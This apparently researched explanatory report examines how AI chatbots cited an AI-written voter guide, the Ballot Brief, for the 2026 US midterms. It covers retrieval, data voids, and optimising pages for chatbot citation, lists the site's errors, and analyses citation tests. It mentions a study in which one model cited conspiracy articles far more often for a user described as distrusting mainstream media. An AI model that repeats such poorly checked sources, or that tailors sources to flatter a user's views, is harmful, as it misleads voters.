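# The Ballot Brief and chatbot answers about the 2026 US midterm elections

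## How chatbots find sources for election questions

In autumn 2026, before the US midterm elections of 3 November, AI chatbots often cited the Ballot Brief when people asked about candidates. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controlled the website, a voter guide built with AI. The day before the vote, the commentator Ben Werdmuller described this as "one right-wing dude and an army of AI slop" dominating election answers. "Slop" is slang for low-quality material that AI systems produce in bulk.

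In a midterm year, Americans elect the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, governors in most states, and many state and local officials, so ballots can be very long. *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes one Californian who had 61 candidates for governor to choose from and another, in Los Angeles County, who had dozens of local contests to vote in. Both turned to Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic.

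### From question to citation

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. Facts about an election can reach its answers in two ways, the first of which is training. The developer trains the model on text that ends at a certain date, so a model whose training text ends in January contains nothing about the result of a primary the following August. The model stores what it retains in billions of numerical settings, with no reliable record of which page supplied which fact.

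The other route is web retrieval, in which the chatbot searches for web pages when a user asks a question and uses their text in its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter post from spring 2026, gives a simplified description in which the model looks for relevant facts, adds what it finds as context and then writes a response. The full process has more points where errors can occur than this description shows.

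When a voter in Michigan types "Who is running for Senate in my state?", the chatbot first has to turn the question into a search query. It may get the state from the user's approximate location or from earlier in the conversation, or it may have to ask. It also has to work out whether the voter means the US Senate or the state senate, since Michigan holds elections for both in 2026. The resulting query might be "Michigan US Senate candidates 2026 general election", and the chatbot may send several variants at once.

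A search index, the kind of catalogue an ordinary search engine uses, then returns a list of pages with titles, addresses and short extracts. For a Senate race, this is a long list that includes the state election office, Wikipedia, the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, newspapers, campaign sites and various voter guides.

The chatbot selects a few pages from this list to read. Companies do not publish their full selection rules, but some factors are clear. The page has to rank well for the query, its text has to load, and it has to answer the question in a form the model can easily extract. A page headed "Who is running for US Senate in Michigan?" with the names directly underneath has an advantage over a scanned PDF from a government office, regardless of either publisher's reputation.

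The text of the chosen pages goes into the model's context, the material it can draw on directly as it writes. The model then combines this text with what it retained from training, and readers can't tell which parts of the answer came from which. If one page dates from before the primary, the answer can include a candidate who has already lost. Answers can also omit candidates. Sanchez, a researcher quoted by CyberScoop, described answers that name one Republican and one Democrat and leave out the third-party candidates, "so the voter thinks these are the [only] two people running". States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the midterms, included questions about who was running for office and found the responses incomplete and inconsistent, though more accurate than they used to be.

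The last step is adding citations, which are links to the pages that the chatbot presents as its sources. A cited page may not support the sentence beside it, and a citation does not show whether the page's publisher is reliable. A link to a state election office looks the same as a link to a one-person website. In one test that CyberScoop reported, the researchers counted linking to a state election website as the most useful thing an answer could do for a voter, but chatbots did so less than 40% of the time.

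The user's wording matters at every step. When the Los Angeles voter asked Claude whom to vote for, it declined. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategy, and it gave her voter guides and a description of each race. Her second question led to a different search, which returned different pages.

Retrieval also explains how a website that was unknown in the summer can shape chatbot answers in the autumn. A page can influence a model through training only if it exists before the developer collects the text and survives the filtering, and the effect doesn't appear until the model is released months later. With retrieval, the page only has to be in the search index when somebody asks. Search engines crawl the web continually and can list a new page within days, sometimes within hours. Any chatbot that draws on the index can then find the page, with no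 change to the model. Corrections can, in principle, take effect just as fast. If the owner fixes an error or a company drops the site from its results, the next answer can be different.

### Where reliable pages run out

A contested Senate race attracts hundreds of articles, and a poor page has to compete with all of them in search results. Races further down the ballot have much less coverage. For a county commission seat or a judgeship, there may be an official list of names, one candidate's website, a social media page that search engines cannot read and perhaps a single newspaper story behind a paywall. Questions about these races are data voids, meaning that few reliable pages address them, so a search easily turns up any page that does, even a poor one. A publisher who uses AI to write a page for every contest in the country can fill thousands of these voids at almost no cost, and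 in many of them that page will be the best match for the query because it is nearly the only one.

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. He would prefer that chatbots use a curated, verified database instead of the whole internet. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the outline of a research project on AI voter guides, also lists a lack of current, local information as a weakness of general chatbots. Voters face the same shortage without AI. When the polling centre AP-NORC asked adults about the midterms for *State of the Facts 2026*, 37% said it was easy to find factual information about the candidates and their positions, down from 45% in 2024. In the 2026 poll, 63% said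 the same about how to register to vote.

An unfilled void can also do harm, because the model may make something up. Around the 2026 Scottish election, the British think tank Demos asked AI services about three real constituencies. According to Anchor Change, the services gave misinformation in response to 34% of the questions, including invented scandals and wrong election dates. Thin local coverage is a plausible cause, but Anchor Change guesses that the AI companies had not given Scotland much attention. The 34% figure is consistent with either explanation.

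News publishers have widened some of these gaps. They can block crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages for search engines and AI companies, usually with a short file on the site that lists which crawlers are allowed. Several major news organisations have blocked AI companies' crawlers because they want payment for their work. Some AI companies use one crawler to collect training text and another for retrieval, and only blocking the second keeps an article out of today's answers. Anchor Change argues that when publishers block the retrieval crawler, chatbots use whatever pages remain open, which gives an opening to people who flood the web with pages made for retrieval.

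The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is. Anchor Change cites an evaluation by Forum AI, a company for which its author has worked as an expert. The evaluation covered more than 12,500 responses from four chatbots, and about 15% of them cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. In one example that doesn't fit the explanation, Claude cited the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has. Thousands of open and reliable pages answer that question, so neither a data void nor a blocked newspaper can account for the choice, and the selection step itself must have gone wrong.

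### Generative engine optimisation

Website owners have practised search engine optimisation since the 1990s. They arrange a page's titles, headings, keywords and links so that it ranks higher in search results, expecting people to click what they see first. Generative engine optimisation developed from this practice and involves writing and arranging web pages so that chatbots are more likely to find, use and cite them.

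Much of search engine optimisation still applies, since a chatbot that relies on a search index will not read a page the index ranks fortieth. But a search engine sends readers to the page, where they can see the design, the advertisements and the "about us" link, while a chatbot takes sentences from a page that readers may never visit. Optimisers therefore focus on individual passages. They write a heading that repeats the question people ask, answer it in the next line, keep blocks of text short and understandable by themselves, and include a recent date. According to the New York Times story, campaign strategists have begun to publish more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points.

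None of this is dishonest in itself, and a county clerk who put the candidate list into plain text under a clear heading would be doing the same thing. The trouble is that the techniques work through a page's form, which is easy to improve, and are little indication of its accuracy, which is harder to achieve. When many pages cover a question, they limit the influence of an optimised one, but in a data void those other pages mostly do not exist.

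### How many Americans ask chatbots about elections

How much this matters depends on how many people ask chatbots about the election, but two news outlets misreported a figure on chatbot use. In June 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), from ABC News, reported that 42% of adults who used chatbots used them to search for information. The day before the election, a photo caption in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also gave the 42% as a share of users. Both attributed the figure to the Pew Research Center, but it was not a share of chatbot users.

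The 42% figure in news reports comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February. Pew first asked whether people ever used a chatbot, and 49% said they did. It then asked those 2,605 users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", and 86% said yes to one item on the list, "To search for information". That equals 42% of all US adults, including those who never use chatbots. Misreading the figure as 42% of chatbot users would give about 21% of adults, half the real share.

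The 42% figure is also not specific to elections, because the survey item covers any search for information. None of the questions Pew published from that survey mentions voting. The closest item is "To get news", to which 13% of all adults said yes.

In October, Pew asked US adults directly whether they were using chatbots for election information, and 8% said they were, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). That is 15% of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), in which the local news site FingerLakes1.com drew on Pew's detailed tables. Other surveys asked different questions. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers what registered voters expected to do, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers politics in general,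 and Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* covers news. The table compares the surveys, with the pollsters' own words in quotation marks.

| Survey | Dates and respondents | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | 12–18 October 2026; 5,273 US adults | Whether they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% of adults; 15% of chatbot users |
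| Anchor Change, with the Rainey Center | Spring 2026; voters | Whether they had at any time turned to AI to "learn about politics or make a decision as a voter" | 9% |
| Caucus AI, with Change Research | 5–10 May 2026; 1,892 registered voters | Which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates running in 2026 | 15% very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot |
| AP-NORC | 29 July–10 August 2026; 1,036 US adults | How often they "get information about the government" from a chatbot | 11% at least once a day |
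| AP-NORC | Same survey | Where they "generally go first to check" whether midterm news is true | 4% to a chatbot |
| Verasight | 6–16 March 2026; 1,000 US adults | Their reasons "when using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" | 56% never do so |
| Pew Research Center | 18–24 August 2025; 5,153 US adults | How often they get news from chatbots | 9% often or sometimes |

Most of the spread in these estimates comes from the wording of the questions. In Verasight's survey, 44% of adults reported some political use of chatbots, but that includes fact-checking a rumour or reading up on a current issue, and the question was worded as if respondents used chatbots for politics unless they picked "never". Caucus AI's 15% comes from people predicting their own behaviour six months before the vote, and the respondents were recruited through online advertisements and text messages. Stanford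 Impact Labs says that 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, but doesn't name the surveys behind that range.

Pew's 8% is the best single figure because Pew asked a randomly recruited panel about this election three weeks before the vote. The country has roughly 270 million adults, so 8% is about 20 million people. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those aged 50 and over.

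People who used chatbots for the election mostly wanted information about candidates. Of the 427 such people in Pew's sample, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 65% had looked for details of their lives and careers, and 71% had checked something they had heard elsewhere. Only 40% had asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, and the same share had asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. The small sample gives a margin of error of 5.7 points, but the gap between candidates and procedure is far larger. This gap matters because AI companies have arranged vetted sources mainly for procedural questions, while chatbots depend much more on the open web for questions about candidates.

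Counts of people who choose to use chatbots also leave out those who see an AI answer without asking for one. Google and other search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, and these also draw on web pages. In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults ever read such summaries. Eddy (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that by December, 77% came across them at least sometimes. Caucus AI found that 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share who expected to use a chatbot, but cautioned that nobody knows how many political searches bring up a summary. In AP-NORC's poll, 37% of adults said they would first use an internet search to check a piece of midterm news.

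## What the Ballot Brief is and what it got wrong

### The site in June 2026

An early version of the Ballot Brief was online by 7 June 2026, five months before the election, on a Cloudflare hosting service. Its home page, The Ballot Brief's *Democracy Decoded*, offered "a cleaner, more comprehensive guide to the 2026 midterms". Visitors could enter a ZIP code to list federal and statewide candidates, or a full street address for local contests such as school boards. Short entries on eight Senate races, eight races for governor and six House districts appeared below the search box, followed by a calendar and links for registering and voting.

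In June, the site consisted largely of short text with links to other organisations' research. Most entries had a label rating the race, such as "Toss-Up" or "Lean R", and a few sentences about the current office-holder and the state's politics. The Senate entries also had candidates' names, or "TBD" (to be determined) where a name should have been. Nearly every entry ended with a link for following the race, usually on Ballotpedia. The home page linked to VoteSmart, a nonprofit database, for candidates' positions and votes, and to OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, for their donors.

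The "about" page of the Ballot Brief described "a nonpartisan election information project" that would take voters from "who represents me?" to "what are they saying?" as quickly as possible, partly through videos of the candidates. It made no endorsements. The page said the site was "designed to call out when public data is incomplete instead of hiding uncertainty". If the lookup could not find local contests, it would show federal and statewide information instead and direct the voter to official tools. The page named no owner, editor or staff, and did not mention AI.

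Three longer guides did have a byline, "Reported by The Ballot Brief Editorial Team": *Ballot Info for the Senate map*, *Ballot Info for House races* and *Ballot Info for governor races*. They contain little reporting; none names a candidate in the 2026 elections, and most of their advice would suit any election year, such as checking who is running, looking up their positions and following the money. The House guide rightly recommends the official district lookup as "better than guessing from ZIP code alone", because congressional districts do not follow ZIP boundaries, but the site's home page offered a ZIP code as the quick option. The Senate guide discusses whether Georgia's race "stays red", meaning Republican, but a Democrat, Jon Ossoff, held the seat, as the home page correctly stated.

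Some of the June text reads as if nobody had checked it before publication. According to a note beside the search box, the address lookup needed "a configured Google Civic API key", a kind of password that lets one program request data from another. That instruction was for whoever was building the site and was no use to voters. The word "clean" also recurs, in "a cleaner starting point", "a cleaner Senate research workflow", "the cleanest reading" and a heading on how to evaluate candidates "cleanly". Perhaps somebody asked an AI tool for a cleaner design and the tool repeated the word in the text, but that is a guess.

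A line at the bottom of the home page introduced the three guides as dedicated pages that "give search engines and voters clearer entry points". Writing separate pages for separate searches is ordinary search engine optimisation, though site owners rarely tell their readers about it. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes the Ballot Brief as a site designed to influence how chatbots answer election questions. The June line shows only that the pages were meant partly for search engines, and it does not mention chatbots.

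### What had changed by the autumn

On 12 September the site had its own web address, a new layout and a broader claim about its coverage. The new home page, The Ballot Brief's *See Who's on Your 2026 Ballot by ZIP Code*, offered visitors "every federal, statewide, and local race in your district". In June the equivalent passage had included a warning that ZIP code results were strongest for statewide and federal offices. The September page still linked to the full address lookup "for more local races", so a ZIP code alone did not produce all of them.

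The page's code, which visitors do not normally see, contained more material for search engines. One tag told the crawler of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that it could list the page, follow its links and show extracts of any length. Many websites have such tags, which show that somebody had taken care over how search engines would handle the page.

Much of the June text remained after the redesign, so voters and crawlers could still read it seven weeks before the election. Seven of the eight Senate entries were word-for-word the same, including several with serious errors.

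As of 20 October, The Ballot Brief's lookup page, *Who's On My Ballot?*, had a notice directly under the main heading: "We use AI to research and write election information. Errors are possible." The notice also advised readers to verify important details with official sources. This was a real improvement on "Reported by The Ballot Brief Editorial Team", but it does little for people who read the site's text through a chatbot, because they see the notice only if the chatbot repeats it or they open the link.

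The October page also described the site's sources in more detail. According to its explanation of the lookup, all candidate names came from the certified lists that state and county election offices publish once they have decided who qualifies for the ballot. The site then added "context" from campaign finance disclosures and the candidates' own published materials. Each race linked to the election office so users could check the information.

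Much of the page was written as questions and answers. One heading was "Who is running in the 2026 midterm elections?", and the answer started on the next line. Generative engine optimisation favours this layout, but libraries and government offices have also used it for help pages for decades, so the layout alone does not show whom the page was for. The answer under that heading gave the number of offices on the ballot and referred the reader to the lookup, but it contained no candidates' names.

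By October the Ballot Brief was offering newsrooms, libraries and civic organisations a free version of the lookup for their own websites. This can bring the site that provides the tool more visitors and, if the host links back, a higher position in search results. The page also advertised two other sites "from this team". The Community Brief covered local government budgets, and Homebuying Brief covered income limits for down payment assistance. Like ballots, budgets and income limits vary from place to place, and an automated publisher can produce a page for each place.

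### Ben Torres Ezrick's career

Werdmuller says Ezrick's most recent position was chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video platform that Werdmuller calls far-right. Rumble (2025) announced his appointment as its first chief marketing officer on 12 June 2025. The company wanted him to help win new audiences and customers for its video platform, cloud computing business and planned cryptocurrency wallet.

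He came to Rumble from Zoom, the video-meeting company, where he was head of brand. There he introduced its AI assistant, AI Companion, and led an effort to present Zoom as a product for office collaboration in general. Before that he worked at Google, where he was responsible for the brand and growth of Google Maps and ran consumer marketing at Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. He also worked on marketing for reviews, photographs and other content contributed by users across Google's search engine and Maps. Earlier, he launched a marketing department for advertising sales at AT&T and worked at the advisory firm MediaLink, the production company Katalyst Media and the advertising agency Ogilvy.

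Everything on that list is marketing, advertising or sales, mostly for technology and media companies. The announcement mentions no work in journalism or election administration. Ezrick's background would help explain why the Ballot Brief was easy to find. It reveals little about why he started a voter guide, and the statement Rumble published in his name is about free speech and free enterprise, not elections.

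### Eight statements on the June home page

The table compares eight statements on the Ballot Brief's June home page with the facts at the time. "R" stands for Republican and "D" for Democrat.

| Subject | On the June home page | The facts in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, Senate | Chuck Grassley (R) is the incumbent and may or may not run | Grassley won a six-year term in 2022. The seat up in 2026 was that of Joni Ernst (R), who had announced in September 2025 that she would not run |
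| Colorado, Senate | Michael Bennet (D) is the incumbent | Bennet also won a six-year term in 2022 and was running for governor. John Hickenlooper (D) held the seat up in 2026 |
| Michigan, Senate | Gary Peters (D) faces Mike Rogers (R) | Peters had announced in January 2025 that he would not run |
| Minnesota, Senate | Tina Smith (D) is the incumbent candidate | Smith had announced in February 2025 that she would not run |
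| North Carolina, Senate | Thom Tillis (R) is the incumbent candidate | Tillis had announced in June 2025 that he would not run |
| Wisconsin, governor | Tony Evers (D) is eligible for a third term | Evers was eligible, but had announced in July 2025 that he would not run |
| California's 13th House district | John Duarte (R) holds the seat | Duarte lost it to Adam Gray (D) in November 2024 |
| The Senate as a whole | Democrats are defending more seats | Republicans were defending 22 of the 35 seats and Democrats 13 |

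A careful reader could have caught the Colorado error from the entry itself, which gave 2022 as the year Bennet last won. Senators serve six-year terms, according to The Candidate's *Federal political discovery*, a directory of federal candidates, so that seat would next be up in 2028.

The other three Senate entries were wrong or out of date in smaller ways. The New Hampshire entry listed Kelly Ayotte as the expected Republican and described her as a former senator, but she had been the state's governor since January 2025 and was not running for the Senate. The Maine entry listed Susan Collins as seeking a fifth term, though she had already won five. The Georgia entry listed the Republican challenger as "TBD" and included a note that filing "opens early 2026". Candidates have to file before a primary, and the site's own calendar put Georgia's on 19 May, nearly three weeks earlier.

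The entries on governors were much better. The page correctly described the governors of Florida, Georgia, Ohio and Michigan as barred by term limits from running again, and it had the right incumbents in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Texas. Ballotpedia's *2026 elections* confirms the Ohio entry and names the candidates, whom the entry left out: Democrat Amy Acton, Republican Vivek Ramaswamy and Libertarian Don Kissick. The page was also right that Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to control the Senate and three to control the House.

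The errors would have mattered most to someone who wanted to know who was on the ballot. The Iowa Senate entry named a senator who was not up for election and did not name any of the candidates. The Black Hawk County Democrats' website, *BHC Democrats Candidate Hub*, lists Josh Turek as the Democratic candidate for the seat being contested. On 12 September, three months after Iowa's primary, the Ballot Brief still had "TBD" in his place.

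Michigan's was the only Senate entry that changed over the summer, and the revision was quite good. It described the seat as open because Peters was retiring, and reported that Mallory McMorrow had suspended her campaign on 5 July, leaving Haley Stevens and Abdul El-Sayed to compete for the Democratic nomination. It also warned that ballots printed before her withdrawal might still include her name. More than five weeks after the 4 August primary, however, the entry still presented Stevens and El-Sayed as competing for the nomination. Guides.vote's *Non-Partisan Voters' Guides*, which journalists and researchers produce, correctly listed El-Sayed against Rogers for November.

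The new features also had problems. One of the three "Trending Candidate Videos" on the September home page was of Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, who won a six-year term in 2024 and was not a candidate in 2026.

Readers on the site could check these Senate entries against other sources. Each entry had a Ballotpedia link underneath, and a general note referred readers to Ballotpedia or their state's election office for the most current lists. A chatbot that takes two sentences from an entry may omit the link and the note.

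### Partisan slant or outdated knowledge

The errors do not mostly help Republicans. They should if they were deliberate, as some readers might suspect because the site's owner had worked at Rumble. An incumbent usually has an advantage, so presenting a retiring office-holder as a candidate makes that person's party look stronger than it is. The page did this for three Democrats (Peters, Smith and Evers) and one Republican (Tillis). Listing Duarte gave Republicans a House seat that they had lost, and another entry wrongly listed Donald Trump as the 2024 winner in New York's 17th district, which Kamala Harris narrowly carried. The entry for Pennsylvania's 8th district erred in Democrats' favor, describing them as "fighting to hold on" to a seat that a Republican had won in 2024.

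The statement that Democrats were defending more seats would make the Senate map look harder for them than it was. But the same sentence also described Republicans as having "structural disadvantages in several key states", which is hard to read as Republican messaging. The descriptions of individual politicians were bland, and perhaps the warmest called Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, "one of the most popular governors in the country".

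Timing explains the errors better than party does. The statement about Senate seats was true of the 2024 election, when Democrats and their independent allies defended 23 of 34. Duarte held his seat until January 2025, and Peters, Smith, Tillis and Evers were plausible candidates at the start of that year. Old information was enough to get the term limits right, because they had been predictable since those governors won their last elections in 2022. A language model working without web retrieval would produce this mixture of correct and outdated statements if its knowledge faded out around the end of 2024. News coverage of any event keeps growing for months afterwards, so a model's training data has little text about the last weeks before its cut-off. That would fit the Duarte error, because the count in his district was so close that the result wasn't clear until December.

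A cut-off date cannot explain two details. The page correctly reported that Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire was retiring, but missed the retirements of Peters and Smith, who had both announced theirs before she did in March 2025. A person may have supplied the Shaheen entry, or the model may have picked up that story and missed the other two. The page also named the wrong senators for Iowa and Colorado. Both states had Senate races in 2026, but neither Grassley's seat nor Bennet's was ever due for election that year, so these entries were not outdated. Each state's two senators are elected on different schedules, and a model writing about "Iowa's Senate race" can easily name the better-known one.

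Another voter guide, What's On My Ballot, made the same kind of mistake. Its home page, *Know exactly what you're voting on*, showed polling figures from March 2026 for a Michigan Senate race between Elissa Slotkin and Mike Rogers, and for a race between Ruben Gallego and Kari Lake, who had competed in Arizona. Slotkin and Gallego had won those races in 2024, and neither seat was up again in 2026, so there was no race to poll. The guide has no known connection to Ezrick. It discloses that it uses AI to explain ballot measures but makes no such disclosure about its race pages. The similar mistakes suggest that building voter guides quickly with AI tools risks this kind of error, whatever the owner's politics.

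It is harder to tell whether the text was already out of date when it went online or became so later. The Iowa entry gave Grassley's age as 92, which he reached in September 2025. By then Peters, Smith, Tillis and Evers had all announced that they were leaving. If the text was written after his birthday, it was wrong from the start, which suggests that a model with old knowledge produced it and nobody checked the result. This is weak evidence, because anybody preparing a 2026 guide in advance could have worked out how old he would be.

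The home page shows no slant, but the rest of the site could still be slanted. A partisan could leave the basic facts alone and shape the candidates' profiles, for example by choosing which votes and quotations to include. The 22 short entries are not enough evidence to rule that out.

### Errors in candidate profiles

The Washington Post examined the live site in the autumn and found what it called "numerous mistakes", three of which Werdmuller quotes. The site credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, an error that Microsoft's Copilot repeated to the newspaper. It merged two men named Robert Garcia, both running in California, into one profile. It also gave several House members the wrong committee posts.

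These mistakes differ in kind from those in the June entries. Certified lists, which the site said it started from, would have prevented the error about Peters, since his name would not be on one. They would not have helped with Husted, because a certified list has names, offices and usually parties, but nothing about bills or committees. That information belongs to the "context" the site added afterwards, which AI researched and wrote with no official document to copy from.

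Husted joined the Senate in January 2025, when Ohio's governor appointed him to the seat JD Vance had left to become vice-president, so he cast no Senate votes before then. An editor who knew Ohio politics would have caught the mistake, as would a program that compared each bill's date with the date a member took office. The quoted passage does not name the bill, so it is unclear whether the site confused Husted with Vance, mistook a supportive comment for a vote or made the claim up.

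The Garcia error probably happened when the site combined its sources. If software matches records by name alone, it puts everything it finds about two people with the same name into one profile. Databases had this problem long before language models existed. The usual solution is to match records by a unique identifier, such as the number the Federal Election Commission gives each candidate for Congress. The error is serious in a voter guide because a voter may credit one man with the other's record, even if each sentence in the profile is true of one of them.

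The incorrect committee posts may be out of date. House members receive new assignments after each election, so a model that relied on text from before 2025 would get many of them wrong. Committee posts matter less to most voters than who is on the ballot, but they are easy to check because the House publishes the current lists.

Werdmuller regards mistakes like these as inevitable when a site uses AI to produce content at scale "with little oversight". The home page supports the point about oversight. Its Senate section had only eight entries, in the site's most visible place, and a person with Ballotpedia open could have corrected them all in an hour, but most went uncorrected from early June to mid-September. The profiles were far more numerous and harder to check, so there is little reason to think that anyone reviewed them more closely. The quoted passage gives examples of errors but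 no total, so it doesn't show whether half the profiles had errors or one in a hundred.

A wrong detail in a profile is also harder for a reader to notice than a wrong name at the top of a race. Many Iowans know that Grassley was not up for election, but few Ohioans know whether a particular bill passed before or after Husted arrived in Washington, so a claim that he supported it sounds plausible.

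## What the tests of the Ballot Brief show

Mistakes in a voter guide matter more when chatbots send people to it. The Washington Post asked chatbots about the election in autumn 2026 and checked which websites they cited. Its story, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, appeared on 30 October, four days before the vote. Werdmuller quotes the main results.

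ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers to questions about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude first used nonprofits' established voter guides, but in the Post's second round of tests it "started frequently linking" to the Ballot Brief.

The 22% and 75% are citation rates, the share of tested answers that cite a site at least once. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) calls this measure citation prevalence and distinguishes it from citation share, a site's share of all links across the answers. If a chatbot puts eight links in every answer, and one of them goes to the Ballot Brief in three answers out of four, its citation rate for the site is 75%, but the site receives about 9% of the links.

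### What a citation rate depends on

The passages that Werdmuller quotes do not give the number of questions, their wording, the places they concerned or the dates of the two rounds. They also do not specify which version of each chatbot the Post used or whether it asked each question more than once. All these details affect a citation rate, but a short comment with a link to the story, like Werdmuller's post, would not normally include them.

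The more answers a test collects, the more precise its rate can be. Chatbots write with some randomness and run new searches each time, so the same question can produce different sources ten minutes later. Sielinski sent 200 questions on each of three consumer topics to three AI search tools on nine consecutive days. In one sample of answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the links and Runner's World about 6%, but the margins of error overlapped so much that the order could have been due to chance. By the usual formula, the Post's 22% has a margin of error of about 8 points if it comes from 100 independent answers, and under 3 points if it comes from 1,000. Chance would almost never produce the 53-point gap between ChatGPT and Copilot, even with only 20 answers from each.

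Part of that gap may come from how many links each chatbot provides. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models the same ten search results for each of five questions about the midterms. On average, Anthropic's Claude models cited 6.4 to 7.3 of the ten pages, and OpenAI's GPT models cited 2.6 to 3.1. If the models had picked pages at random, any one page would have appeared in roughly 70% of the Claude answers and under a third of the GPT answers. A chatbot that cites many pages can therefore have a high citation rate for the Ballot Brief without favouring it. It is unclear whether this applies to Copilot, because the quotations do not include the number of links in its answers.

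The tools also search differently. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a comparison of AI search tools, found no overlap among the tools' top five links in the complete part of its data. Copilot relies on Bing, and the Ballot Brief's September home page had a tag for Bing's crawler, but that tag is too common to give one site an advantage over others.

The wording of the questions probably matters more than any of this. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a disinformation research group, compared generic election questions with adversarial ones, written to provoke bad answers. Chatbots cited mostly government sources for the generic questions and mostly news media for the adversarial ones. A test about how to register to vote would probably produce few citations of the Ballot Brief, while one about candidates for minor offices would probably produce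 more, because few other pages cover those candidates.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot cites the site in 10% of answers about famous Senate races and 90% of answers about local contests. The same chatbot would have a citation rate of 22% in a test with 15 local questions out of 100, and 75% in a test with 81. The Post presumably asked ChatGPT and Copilot the same questions, in which case the mix of questions cannot explain the gap between their figures. The mix still affects how well either figure applies to what voters ask. Voters also ask follow-up questions, and *Scoring With the Engine* warns that tests built from single questions miss conditions people mentioned earlier in a conversation, which can change the answer.

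A voter's location determines which races a question is about. If a voter in a city with several newspapers and a voter in a rural county type the same question, the Ballot Brief will have far less competition from other sources in the rural voter's search.

Even two neighbours may get different citations, because many chatbots keep notes about a user from earlier conversations. Hagar tested the effect of adding one such note while keeping the search results the same. A note that the user liked to read a certain publisher put that publisher among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A note that the user was a Republican moved the citations to the right, by about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A note about a houseplant made no detectable difference. Hagar ran the models in research software, so the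 effects in the companies' own apps may be larger or smaller. But a journalist testing a chatbot with a new account could easily get different sources than someone who has discussed politics with it for a year.

Results also depend on the date of the test, because citations change within weeks. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent commercial questions, mostly about home internet service, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days. For ChatGPT, two-week periods shared 40% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website when they were two weeks apart, and 14% when they were ten weeks apart. Companies also change their products. On about 2 February 2026, during States United's study, Google's AI began replacing some written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions.

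Claude's change between the Post's two rounds could therefore have several causes. The Ballot Brief had been revising and adding pages, Anthropic may have changed the model or its search tool, and the Post may have asked different questions. If the questions were the same, the nonprofit guides that Claude used in the first round would still have been available, so a lack of reliable pages could not explain why it began to cite the Ballot Brief.

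### From a citation to a vote

The Post's figures are good evidence that chatbots cited the site, because links are easy to count. They are not enough to show that the site supplied the content of the answers, that chatbots repeated its errors, or that the site influenced voters, each of which needs separate evidence.

A link doesn't prove that the page supplied the sentence beside it, because the model may have relied on its training instead. When Chen and Koudas reran their questions, ChatGPT's own search had retrieved every page it cited, but 46% of its mentions of brands had no supporting page. A model may rely on its training for a famous senator, as it may for a famous brand, but it is unlikely to have retained anything about a candidate for county commission, so a page cited for that candidate probably did supply the content. A chatbot can also use the Ballot Brief but cite another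 site, in which case the citation rate understates the Ballot Brief's role.

Copilot's response to the Post contained one of the Ballot Brief's errors, a false claim about Jon Husted's support for a bill. This is the best evidence that the site supplied an answer's content, because two sources seldom make the same odd mistake independently. It is not conclusive, because the site used AI to write its text and the model behind Copilot could have made the mistake by itself. The Post could have checked by asking again with the Ballot Brief excluded from the search, but the quotations include no such check. Copying is still the likelier explanation, given how often Copilot cited the site. The quotations do not show whether any chatbot repeated the site's other errors.

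ISD found no clear relationship between what chatbots cited and how accurate they were. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did about equally well, although the number and type of sources they cited differed drastically. Meta's Muse Spark often cited Facebook and Instagram, but these citations had no clear connection to its errors.

Hagar included one article with a false claim or conspiracy theory among the ten search results for each question. Claude Opus 5.5 cited these articles in 24% of its answers, and in 54% when a note described the user as distrusting mainstream media and developing a theory about the election's integrity. The three OpenAI models never cited them. Hagar cautions that a citation is not necessarily an endorsement, since an answer may link to a false story to correct it.

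The quotations don't show that the Ballot Brief influenced any voter. Copilot gave the Husted answer to a newspaper that was testing the chatbot. To influence a vote, such an answer would have to reach a voter who believed it and cared about the point. Experiments on chatbot persuasion are a better guide than these quotations to what happens after that.

The number of voters the site could have reached is also smaller than Werdmuller suggests. Werdmuller argues in the post that the site gave Ezrick "outsize influence", but relies on Pew's figure of 42% of adults, which covers searches on any subject. For election information, Pew's October figure was 8% of adults, and the figure in a September survey that Hagar cites was 11% of registered voters.

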